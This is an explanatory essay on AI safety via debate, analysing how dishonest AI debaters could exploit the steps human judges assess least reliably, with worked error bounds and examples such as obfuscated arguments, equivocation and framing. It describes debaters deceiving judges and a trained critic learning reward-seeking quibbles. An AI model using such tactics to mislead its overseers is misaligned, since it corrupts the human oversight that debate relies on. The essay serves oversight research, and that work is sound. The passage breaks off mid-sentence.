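# How dishonest debaters can exploit the steps a human judge assesses least reliably

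## How AI debate leaves one step for a human to judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model standing in for one, decides which wins. The verdict is the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*, and later versions mostly keep its outline but change the rules about who may say what.

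The proposal responds to a limit of ordinary human feedback. A person can show the system how to do some tasks, and can grade others that he cannot perform, such as a robot doing a backflip. But he can neither produce nor grade some answers, because they are too long or contain a flaw too subtle for him to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but he would then have to judge whether it is real, and the objection may itself be flawed. In a debate, one system answers, another objects, the first replies, and they continue until they reach something the human can decide.

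*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of contracts, where misplaced commas have lost companies and governments millions of dollars. Anyone training a model to draft contracts therefore needs to know that every passage is right, but paying experts to read each draft in full for a single training label is far too expensive. An expert could instead read only the one sentence that two opposing systems disagree about.

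### From ten steps to one

For example, an empty warehouse receives ten deliveries, of 12, 7, 15, 9, 14, 8, 17, 6, 11 and 13 crates, so it now holds 112 crates. The proposer, the debater who defends an answer, is dishonest and claims that it holds 122. The judge has time for only one addition.

The critic, the debater who attacks the answer, disputes the total. The rules now require the proposer to state the running total after the fifth delivery, and it truthfully gives 57. The critic accepts the first half and disputes the second, in which five deliveries supposedly take the stock from 57 to 122. The proposer then gives 92 as the total after the seventh delivery, and the critic disputes the stretch from 57 to 92. The proposer truthfully gives 65 as the total after the sixth delivery, and the critic disputes the seventh. The judge now has a stock of 65, a delivery of 17 and a claimed result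 of 92. He adds 17 to 65, gets 82, and awards the debate to the critic.

If the proposer had put the lie earlier by claiming 67 after the fifth delivery, the critic would have picked the first half instead. When the starting point is right and the end point is wrong, any midpoint the proposer claims leaves at least one half false, so the critic can keep picking a false half until a single false step is left. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a thousand steps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. An honest proposer is safe because all its totals are true, so the debate ends on a true step whichever halves a dishonest critic picks.

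Most arguments do not come in numbered steps, so debate narrows them less neatly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sketches a debate over a large change to a piece of software. The critic alleges that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it line by line. The critic picks out one line, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), and says that the library does not behave as claimed. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle that by looking up a version number, without having to understand the rest of the code.

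### Why one flaw is enough

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on the researchers' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. If the claim holds, honesty should win more often, and the best strategy for two debaters trained to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

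A second rule gives the refuter its advantage. To win, a debater need only expose a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. In competitive debating between humans, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving a point unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets a debate stay short. The full case for an answer is a branching tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it. A debater that switches to a new line of argument concedes the old one. In the paper's example, two systems argue over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, and the one that began with Alaska loses if it switches to Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten Alaska.

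The rule fits some arguments badly. A case built from several weak pieces of evidence may be sound even though no single piece is conclusive. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also expect some judges to find the rule unintuitive. A judge who sees a debater lose a minor point may still believe that debater's more moving point.

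### What zero-sum reward does

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other side's loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a current version in which a weaker model judges each exchange eight times. If the share of verdicts for the proposer is *r*, the proposer earns *r* and the critic 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. (The payoffs add up to one rather than zero, which makes no difference to the incentives.)

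Giving the debaters opposed rewards keeps the critic motivated to look for faults, because a debater that lets a lie pass gives up reward. If the designers instead rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the pair could earn full reward by agreeing on a consistent falsehood, since the designers have no independent test of honesty.

Each debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so a critic gets the same reward whether the judge wrongly rejects a sound answer or rightly rejects a false one. Irving and colleagues stress that their rules do not force anyone to lie, since both debaters may defend the same answer, but the reward still favours lying when a lie would win.

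Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge unopposed. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, traces this baseline to a study that hired competitive debaters from New York University. In some experiments, researchers assign the consultant a side, which may be the false one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it worked out itself. This avoids handicapping the consultant by making it defend an answer it would not have given.

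### Human judgment as an oracle

Theorists of debate model the judge as an oracle. In computer science an oracle is a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step, with no account of how it got there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write it as a function from strings of bits to a single bit:

O : {0,1}ˡ → {0,1}

The oracle takes a question encoded in *l* bits and answers yes or no. It is used within a procedure that a person could in principle follow from beginning to end. Some of the instructions are mechanical, and others call for judgment, which the oracle supplies. In one example, a researcher reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher adds up the results mechanically but asks the oracle whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw.

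The procedure can be drawn as a tree with the disputed claim at the top. Each claim splits into sub-claims that together settle it, and the branches end in leaves, which are questions small enough to put to a human. In the warehouse example, every split is in two, and a claim that some stretch of additions is correct holds exactly when the claims about its two halves both hold. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Beth Barnes pictures one debater with such a tree in its head while the other moves through it looking for a flawed leaf. If a searcher trying hard to find a flaw ends up at a sound leaf, that is evidence for the whole tree.

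Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the number of questions a human has to answer stays fixed however long the procedure grows. This greatly reduces the human's work, but it also means that the verdict on a million-step argument can depend on one human answer.

How much hangs on it shows in the notation of the 2018 paper. Let *q* be the question, *x* the proposer's statement, *y* the critic's reply, and let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) equal 1 if the judge sides with the proposer after reading all three. The proposer can be sure of winning a two-statement debate exactly when

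∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, some statement survives every possible reply. The theorem treats *H* as the standard of correctness, so within the theory the judge makes no mistakes. With a fallible human judge, the condition is harder to meet, because a true answer loses if the critic can find a single reply that leads the judge to a wrong verdict.

The theory allows for some human variability. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, so he may answer the same question differently on different days. Asking repeatedly deals with this variation, but it doesn't help with questions he gets wrong every time. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues included among their open problems the case of an oracle that errs on some subset of questions.

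### Who picks the disputed step

In proposer-critic debate, as Elasky and colleagues define it, the proposer produces a solution and argues for it, the critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the solution. The rules don't divide the solution into steps. The critic chooses which passage to attack, and the judge decides how far to look beyond it. Kenton and colleagues use a game of this kind, in which the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of what he thinks of the reasoning. A critic who finds a real error that doesn't change the answer should therefore lose.

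Recursive debate makes the narrowing part of the rules. The debaters zoom in on one branch of the tree and the human rules only on the sub-problem at its end, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe it. In the usual version the proposer splits the claim into sub-claims and the critic chooses which of them to contest, round after round. One of the 2023 protocols gets there in a single move: the proposer writes out the entire calculation, the critic names the location of an alleged mistake, and the judge reads only what he needs to check that location. (This version relies on cross-examination, the separate questioning of copies of a debater that cannot communicate.)

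In prover-estimator debate, the proposer, called the prover, still splits the claim into sub-claims, but its opponent, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. The prover, rather than the estimator, then chooses which sub-claim to pursue, looking for one where the estimator's probability is wrong.

In each of these formats, a debater who is being trained to win picks the step that the judge assesses. These steps are not a random sample, so the judge's error rate on ordinary steps may be a poor guide to his error rate on them. In the recursive formats, the proposer also decides what the steps are.

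### Two dishonest ways to win

Suppose one step of an argument concerns the average speed of a courier who drives to a depot at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long as the fast one. Suppose the judge instead takes the midpoint of the two speeds, gets 45 km/h, and feels sure of it.

A dishonest proposer can exploit the human judge by placing a falsehood at a step the judge will accept, then building the rest of the argument flawlessly on it to reach a false conclusion. The honest critic can do everything the theory asks by finding the false step, bringing the debate to it and explaining the error, and still lose if the explanation doesn't convince the judge. Irving and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether any argument will help once a debater opens with a falsehood that the human already believes.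 This problem is separate from the better-known one of obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater knows the argument has a flaw but cannot locate it.

A dishonest critic exploits the same weakness by disputing a true step that the judge will reject. The honest proposer writes 40. The critic ignores the other steps and insists on 45, and the judge agrees. Under the one-flaw rule, the whole answer then fails, regardless of how many other steps the judge would have approved.

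A dishonest critic seems to have an easier task than a dishonest proposer, at least in theory. The proposer needs a step that the judge is likely to misjudge and that leads to the particular false conclusion it wants. The critic can attack any such step in its opponent's argument, and a longer honest argument contains more of them. An honest proposer can respond by splitting the disputed step into smaller ones. For example, to show that driving to a depot at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, it can suppose the depot is 60 km away. The outward trip then takes two hours and the return takes one, and 120 km in three hours is 40 km/h. A judge who gets the original step wrong may well assess each of these correctly. However, the proposer has to foresee where the judge will go wrong, and some steps that judges get wrong can't be split so easily.

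## Average judge error and the error an opponent can select

Most steps in an argument are easier to assess than the one about the courier's average speed, so a judge who gets that step wrong may still be right about nearly all the steps he sees. How often he reaches the correct verdict depends on which steps he gets wrong.

### Natural and induced distributions

Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that the judge decides step *x* wrongly, and let a distribution μ give the probability that he meets each step. His average-case error over μ weights the error on each step by that probability:

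E_μ[*e*] = Σ μ(*x*) · *e*(*x*)

A judge's average error can change with the distribution of steps he assesses, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which steps it covers. His worst-case error is the largest value of *e*(*x*) among the steps an opponent could present to him, however rare those steps are.

In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute on systematic human errors, Hilton and Irving distinguish two distributions of questions. The natural distribution might be the mix that people normally receive. The induced distribution is the mix that reaches the leaves of the debate tree once the debaters have learned to play well. Hilton and Irving warn that the two could be very different, because debaters might concentrate their queries on a small and unusual set of questions, most of which are among the few per cent of natural questions that humans get wrong. A low error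 rate on natural questions would then not make the debate safe.

Researchers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording which steps reach the judge, but they may be unable to specify the natural distribution. The record of steps doesn't show which ones the judge got wrong, so his error rate remains an assumption under either distribution.

Something similar happens in courts, where litigants tend to settle cases with clear outcomes, so judges mostly see the unclear ones. In *The Judging Game*, Sandroni and Katz argue that under the right conditions this selection makes the decisions of competent, mostly impartial judges look like political bias or coin tosses. This can happen even if nobody wants the judge to err, whereas in a debate one side may benefit from the judge's errors.

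### A judge with a 2.5% average error

Consider an invented judge whose natural distribution contains three classes of step.

| Class of step | Share of natural steps | Judge's error | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Harder | 8% | 5% | 0.4 points |
| Weak | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| All steps | 100% | | 2.5% |

This judge would assess about 97.5% of a random sample of natural steps correctly. Almost half of his errors would come from just 2% of the steps. Of the three classes, the one he judges least accurately has an error rate of 60%.

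Suppose a dishonest debater gets a weak step in front of him in a share *s* of debates, and the other debates end on a random natural step. His error is then

0.6*s* + 0.025(1 − *s*)

If the debater's steering always succeeds, the judge's error is 60%. If it succeeds half the time, the error is about 31%. Even if it succeeds only once in ten tries, the error is about 8%, more than three times the average.

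In training, a debater that must either always lie or always tell the truth gets more reward from lying only if lies beat the truth more than half the time. If dishonest proposers and dishonest critics steer equally well, this happens once steering succeeds in about 83% of debates. Even below that rate, a debater that can recognise which debates it can steer would do better by lying in those and being honest in the rest.

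A longer argument gives a dishonest critic more steps to attack. If each step of an honest argument is drawn independently from the natural distribution, an argument of *n* steps contains at least one weak step with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33% for 20 steps and 87% for 100. A critic that always finds a weak step when there is one, and always gets the judge to rule on it, would defeat a true answer in about a fifth of the 20-step debates and just over half of the 100-step ones. Real steps are not independent draws, and an honest proposer that knew the judge's weaknesses would try to avoid them. Still, the very long arguments that debate is meant for are the most likely to contain a weak step.

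### How far selection can multiply the average

An average can still limit the error in debate if the debaters cannot distort the mix of steps too much. Let ν be the induced distribution, and suppose that no step is more than *k* times as likely under ν as under μ. Then ν(*x*) ≤ *k*μ(*x*) for every step, and since *e*(*x*) is never negative,

E_ν[*e*] = Σ ν(*x*) · *e*(*x*) ≤ Σ *k*μ(*x*) · *e*(*x*) = *k* · E_μ[*e*]

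The judge's error in debate is therefore at most *k* times his average error. If *k* is 4, the invented judge errs in at most 10% of debates.

This guarantee weakens quickly as *k* grows. For this judge, the bound reaches 50% at *k* = 20, so it no longer guarantees that he is right more often than wrong. At *k* = 40 it reaches 100% and rules nothing out. Full steering raises weak steps from 2% of the mix to all of it, so *k* is 50 and the bound is 125%. To guarantee an error below 10% against full steering, his average error would have to be below 0.2%, and confirming that would take a great many test steps.

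The bound is loose partly because it uses only the average. Someone who also knew the judge's error rate for each class of step could calculate the worst mix directly. With *k* = 10, an opponent can raise weak steps to 20% of the mix and fill the other 80% with harder ones. The judge's error is then 16%, compared with a bound of 25%.

In one simple case, the length of the argument limits *k*. Suppose a critic may pick any of *n* steps, each drawn from the natural distribution. A particular step can reach the judge only if it is among the *n*, and the probability of that is at most *n* times its natural probability, so *k* is at most *n*. The bound is then 50% for a 20-step argument and uninformative for a 100-step one. This limit does not apply to a proposer that writes its own sub-claims, because it can pose a question whose natural probability is zero, which no finite *k* covers.

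### Errors that voting removes and errors it keeps

A judge's error is random if it varies from day to day or between equally able judges, and systematic if judges keep making the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, and worry only about systematic ones. They ask for limits on the systematic error between human judgments and reality, and between those judgments and the model that simulates them. They leave open how low these limits must be.

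Majority voting affects the two kinds of error differently. If five judges each err independently 10% of the time, the majority errs 0.9% of the time. But if each errs 60% of the time, the majority errs 68% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the judges lean towards.

Replacing the invented judge with a panel of five independent copies of him would cut the average error from 2.5% to 1.4% but raise the error on weak steps from 60% to 68%. Researchers who tested the panel on natural steps would see an improvement, even though a debater that was good at steering the debate toward weak steps would win more often.

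The 60% figure could also mean either that each judge has a 60% chance of erring on any weak step, or that every judge always gets the same 60% of weak steps wrong and the rest right. Testing each step once gives about 60% either way. The second case is worse, because voting doesn't change the result and a debater that can tell which steps judges get wrong wins every time. The worst-case error rate over individual steps is then 100%, although the worst case over classes is still 60%.

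Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, because their errors are correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error scales:

(1/*K*) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

Here *K* is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, doubling the panel halves the variance, but as ρ approaches 1, adding judges stops helping. The best three-judge panel in the study was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge. Three judges as accurate as that one, with independent errors, would have reached about 97%.

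Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges on debates about little-known science and technology. They gave some language-model judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of one model and most held the false belief, voting did not correct the error, and enlarging the panel from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. After a debate, small groups of people voted correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who judged alone.

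*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible reasons why judges do worse on harder questions. Judges may struggle more without making the systematic errors that reward dishonesty, or truth may be losing its advantage, so that debaters on both sides increasingly argue for false claims. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know where the real flaws are, so the paper's datasets include expert labels of errors, in some cases sentence by sentence. One subset contains arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify its errors. A judge who accepted such an argument would be scored as accurate on the verdict despite accepting a faulty step.

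### The four premises behind the worry

The argument that average accuracy overstates safety has four premises:

1. The judge has weak steps.
2. A dishonest debater can predict, at least roughly, which steps they are.
3. The rules let it bring the debate to one of them.
4. Its opponent cannot repair the damage by explaining the step to the judge.

If all four hold, the judge does worse in debate than on natural steps. The argument fails if any one of them is false. They can also be partly true. In the invented example, the steering rate *s* combines how well a debater predicts weak steps with how freely it can reach them.

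Human judges almost certainly assess some steps unreliably. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring (letting an initial figure pull their estimate towards it), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

It is less clear whether anyone can identify the weak steps in advance. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot confidently judge. If the invented judge could recognise and refuse every weak step, his average error would fall to 1.3% and the error on his worst class to 5%. But a judge's confidence is an imperfect guide. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75%, but they discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. This filter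 would also keep confident errors, such as the judge's answer of 45 km/h.

**The debater can predict the judge's errors.** It doesn't need a theory of human psychology to do this, because training rewards whatever wins. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a length limit quickly dominated by writing long critiques, exploiting the judge model's preference for verbose text. A debater can evidently learn to exploit a judge's bias through training, but this bias was crude, and exploiting it didn't depend on choosing a particular step.

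*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence of a finer kind of exploitation. It examines 12 wrong verdicts by a model judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater encouraged an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. These 12 failures show that debaters sometimes find such openings, but not how reliably.

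How far a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward steps the judge assesses poorly depends on the format. Carro and colleagues gave each debater a fixed statement to defend, which left little room for steering. They accept that their results therefore concern average-case robustness, rather than the worst case over claims that an adversary could reach. Recursive debate leaves more room. In the warehouse example, a dishonest proposer could steer by choosing where to put the lie. But if the lie requires several false sub-claims, the honest critic can choose the one that the judge will understand best.

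*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the critic samples sub-problems to which the outcome is sufficiently sensitive, without needing to know which are wrong. An honest critic following it no longer searches for the single flawed step, so the judge sees a broader mix. But the critic still chooses the sample, so unless something constrains that choice, a dishonest critic could favour the steps the judge assesses least reliably.

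The evidence is most divided on whether the honest debater can correct the judge's error. The 2024 study of weak judges also examined 12 wrong verdicts on ProntoQA, a set of logical reasoning problems. In 11 of them, the judge model made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues note that a good explanation might fail with a human judge because it rests on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since a debate explores only one path, the honest debater may get no chance to defend those premises.

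Carro and colleagues directly tested whether debate corrects a judge's errors by using a prompt to give model judges a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt told the judges to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so they may have kept some wrong answers because they were following the prompt.

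Evidence from mathematics tasks points the other way. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a judge with no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off there. An opponent evidently prevented much of the loss of accuracy on those tasks.

### The error left after the honest side has spoken

A defender of debate can object that all these calculations use the wrong error rate, because an honest debater explains a step to the judge before he decides it. The relevant error rate is the one that remains after the explanation. A judge who would answer 45 km/h on his own may well change his mind once he hears why that answer is wrong. If explanation can correct the judge on every weak step, the average error rate of unaided judges will overstate his error rate in debate.

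Studies of human judges support this objection. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes most wrong verdicts in its debates to the correct debater arguing poorly, mainly by choosing poor quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) finds that even skilled human debaters did not make the best use of the evidence, so better debaters might lead to more accurate verdicts. But judges also contributed to the failures in the 2023 study. Of the debates that went wrong, the judge had ended 25% after a single round and had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17%.

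In both studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so an honest debater could help by supplying a missing fact. In the courier case, the judge has all the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help more when it gives the judge information he lacks than when he has to revise a belief he already holds. If so, success with hidden texts is weak evidence that an honest debater can correct the judge's systematic errors.

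The objection does change what researchers ought to measure. Let *d* be the dishonest side's presentation of a step and *h* the honest side's reply. If the honest side replies last, the residual error is

*r*(*x*) = max_*d* min_*h* *e*(*x*, *d*, *h*)

This is the error that remains when the dishonest side presents the step as misleadingly as it can and the honest side gives the best available reply. The averages, the worst case and the *k*-times bound work as before, with *r* in place of *e*. An unaided judge's accuracy no longer determines any of them.

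Residual error can be lower than unaided error on some steps and higher on others. Suppose a good explanation cuts the invented judge's error on weak steps from 60% to 10%. If his error on the other classes stays the same, his average error falls to 1.5%, and a debater that always steers to the weak steps wins only 10% of the time. But suppose a misleading presentation also raises his error on the harder steps from 5% to 30%, despite the best reply. His average error is then 3.5%, and a debater that always steers to the harder steps wins 30% of the time. A list of weak steps compiled without debaters would have identified the wrong class as the most exploitable.

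The honest reply also helps only if the judge uses it well. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, recommends checking whether the judge uses a critique to verify a claim or merely treats it as testimony. A judge who works through the two legs of the courier's journey can correct himself, but one who simply believes the more convincing speaker can still be misled if that speaker is dishonest.

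### Biased judges in a formal model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth after both debaters have argued as well as they can. A debate is ε-truth-promoting in the worst case if this error never exceeds ε, in any possible world and for any outcome of optimal play. It is ε-truth-promoting in expectation if the error averages at most ε. This worst case ranges over states of the world, rather than over the steps an opponent might select.

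In feature debate, the simplest version of the model, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Each debater truthfully reveals *N* of them, and the judge updates his beliefs by the rules of probability. If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the debate error is zero.

A single unrevealed feature can push the judge's error to its maximum, even if he reasons without a mistake. Suppose the question is whether *N* + 1 features all equal exactly 1, in a world where they do. The judge correctly regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so he gives this coincidence a probability of zero. The honest debater runs out of turns before it can reveal the last feature, and the false answer wins. Because such worlds have probability zero, the average error is still zero.

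An honest debater can also run out of turns because its opponent makes it waste them. In another of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, the dishonest debater reveals a feature that seems to refute the true answer, and the honest debater has to spend one or more turns revealing the features that explain it away. The honest debater can rebut any one of these misleading features, but the debate ends before it can rebut them all.

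These constructions concern worst-case worlds, but Kovařík and Carey warn that the same behaviour might become the norm with a biased judge. They suggest modelling bias as a false prior, where the judge reasons correctly from mistaken initial probabilities about the world. They also ask whether debate gets worse only gradually as the judge departs from the ideal, but leave this to future research.

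Their model suggests that the answer depends on the question. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, so a judge who starts with odds four times too high also finishes with odds four times too high. If an unbiased judge would put a claim's odds at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, he puts them at 4 to 9, or 31%, and still thinks the claim is probably false.

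Questions whose answer can flip with each new fact are more dangerous. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1, and the debaters argue over whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A judge who rightly considers 0 and 1 equally likely stays at 50% until he has seen every relevant feature. A judge who wrongly believes that 1s are very rare assumes after each argument that there are no more, so he is almost certain of the answer the current count gives. When a debater reveals another 1, he becomes almost certain of the opposite answer. If 1s are in fact common, the debater who speaks last can decide the verdict.

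Kovařík and Carey propose checking for this kind of failure by reversing the order of the debaters. If this makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In feature debate, the range of answers that optimal debaters may give shows how much can depend on the order, and the debate error is at least half the width of that range. But swapping the order would not reveal the bias of a judge whose odds are four times too high on independent evidence, because he favours the same side whoever speaks last.

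## How a dishonest debater steers a debate to a weak step

A dishonest debater can exploit a weak step only if the debate ends there, so they have to steer the dispute to it. In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates with people as both the debaters and the judge, and the dishonest debaters often managed to move the argument where they wanted. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes several of the tactics below.

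### Ways to move the dispute

Whoever splits a claim into sub-claims decides which steps the debate can reach. Suppose a dishonest proposer wants the judge to accept that a courier averages 45 km/h over a round trip. It offers three sub-claims: he drives out at 30 km/h, he drives back at 60 km/h, and both legs are the same length. All three are true, so an honest critic gains nothing by disputing them. The error is in the inference from these facts to 45, where the judge's intuition goes wrong. Splitting the claim into total distance and total time would have led the judge to the correct average, 40 km/h.

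Dishonest arguments in the OpenAI debates often used claims that were individually true within a framework that led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack such a framework than when it made its own case. The team therefore wanted both debaters to argue for an answer and attack the other's argument.

A dishonest critic can steer a debate just by choosing which sub-claim to contest. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The honest proposer says that someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, because among a thousand people the test flags one who is ill and about fifty who are not. The critic accepts the figures for the disease and the test, and disputes only the 2%. A judge who expects something near 95% will side with the critic.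 The OpenAI rules did not settle who picks the point for the next round, so to be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater pick it.

A debater can also use a term in two senses and settle on one later. In one OpenAI debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement of the ice and air need not, because the air has gone. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. When the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, the debater could say "the iceberg" meant only the ice. When the opponent attacked the claim about spilling, the debater could say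 it meant both. The judge cannot simply penalize vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too.

A dishonest debater can rest its case on a borderline inference from facts that nobody disputes. In one transcript from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the debaters argue over whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater wrongly arguing that it is cites a passage stating that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. It infers that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same thing. Its opponent cites the same passage to show that the two are distinct. Checking the quotation will not help the judge, who has to decide how much the passage implies. Most people can spot the flaw in this inference, but they might miss a similar one in an unfamiliar field.

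Finally, a dishonest debater can keep the judge's attention on one part of the question. If the question is whether a medicine is safe for adults and children, the debater can present good trials in adults and argue about their quality until the debate ends. The judge may then rule on the adult trials alone. The OpenAI debaters did something similar by evading questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest one asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered.

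### Why steering needs no intent

A debater can learn these tactics without intending to deceive. If a critic wins 30% of its debates when it disputes a sum and 45% when it disputes an average, training that rewards wins will make it dispute averages more often, whether or not anything in the system represents why disputing averages works better.

Kenton and colleagues saw a critic learn such a habit despite its instructions. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions to mathematics problems, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By late training it rarely did, and it had learned to pick at ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. A critic prompted to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge model's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few, which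 was enough to earn the critic some reward.

### Three reasons an honest debater loses

A false claim can win without the judge making a mistake. The honest debater may have failed to find the flaw, or found it but failed to explain it simply enough. The loss is purely the judge's error only if the honest debater explained the flaw well and the judge still ruled the wrong way.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) shows how a debater can hide a flaw from an opponent as capable as itself. An obfuscated argument has many steps, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know which one is wrong. The paper's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least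 one of these claims is false but can't tell which to dispute.

The method also works in pure logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks some statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things:

*A*, and *A* ⇒ *F*

Because *F* is false, exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the implication is false; otherwise, *A* itself is false. The debater can split both again in the same way, using new statements that it is equally unsure about. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, one of them false. An honest debater that has to guess at each split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the judge correctly approves a true step and the false claim wins.

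A more accurate judge would not prevent that loss. The judge also can't protect himself by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of honest arguments for two physics problems, and each tree had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

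A debater that has found the flaw still has to explain it to the judge. An expert may know from solving many similar problems that an approach is wrong, but have no short argument to show it. Length limits make this harder. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words so that the critic couldn't win by verbosity, and they acknowledge that this left too little room to explain subtle errors. In the iceberg debate, the honest side could point out that its opponent had first relied on the total displacement and was now defending only the displacement of the ice. This argument was correct and fairly short, but it did not reliably persuade judges.

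That example could count as a poor explanation or as an error by the judge. One way to tell is to show the same judge a full explanation and give him unlimited time. If he then rules correctly, the limits on the explanation and his time were at fault. The judge is at fault if he works through both legs of the journey and still thinks that the courier averages 45 km/h.

Experiments with models have had trouble separating the two. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to set a critic's reward. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions. Its slow progress might reflect weak explanations, but the researchers think a stubborn judge or noisy feedback is more likely.

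Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. In those two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked claims much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Because both problems appeared in the same pairs, we can't tell from this comparison how much harm either would do alone.

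### How the three reasons combine

Let *f* be the probability that the honest debater finds the flaw, *g* the probability that it can then explain it within the limits of the debate, and *j* the probability that the judge rules correctly once he has heard a good explanation. If the honest side loses whenever any of these fails, then

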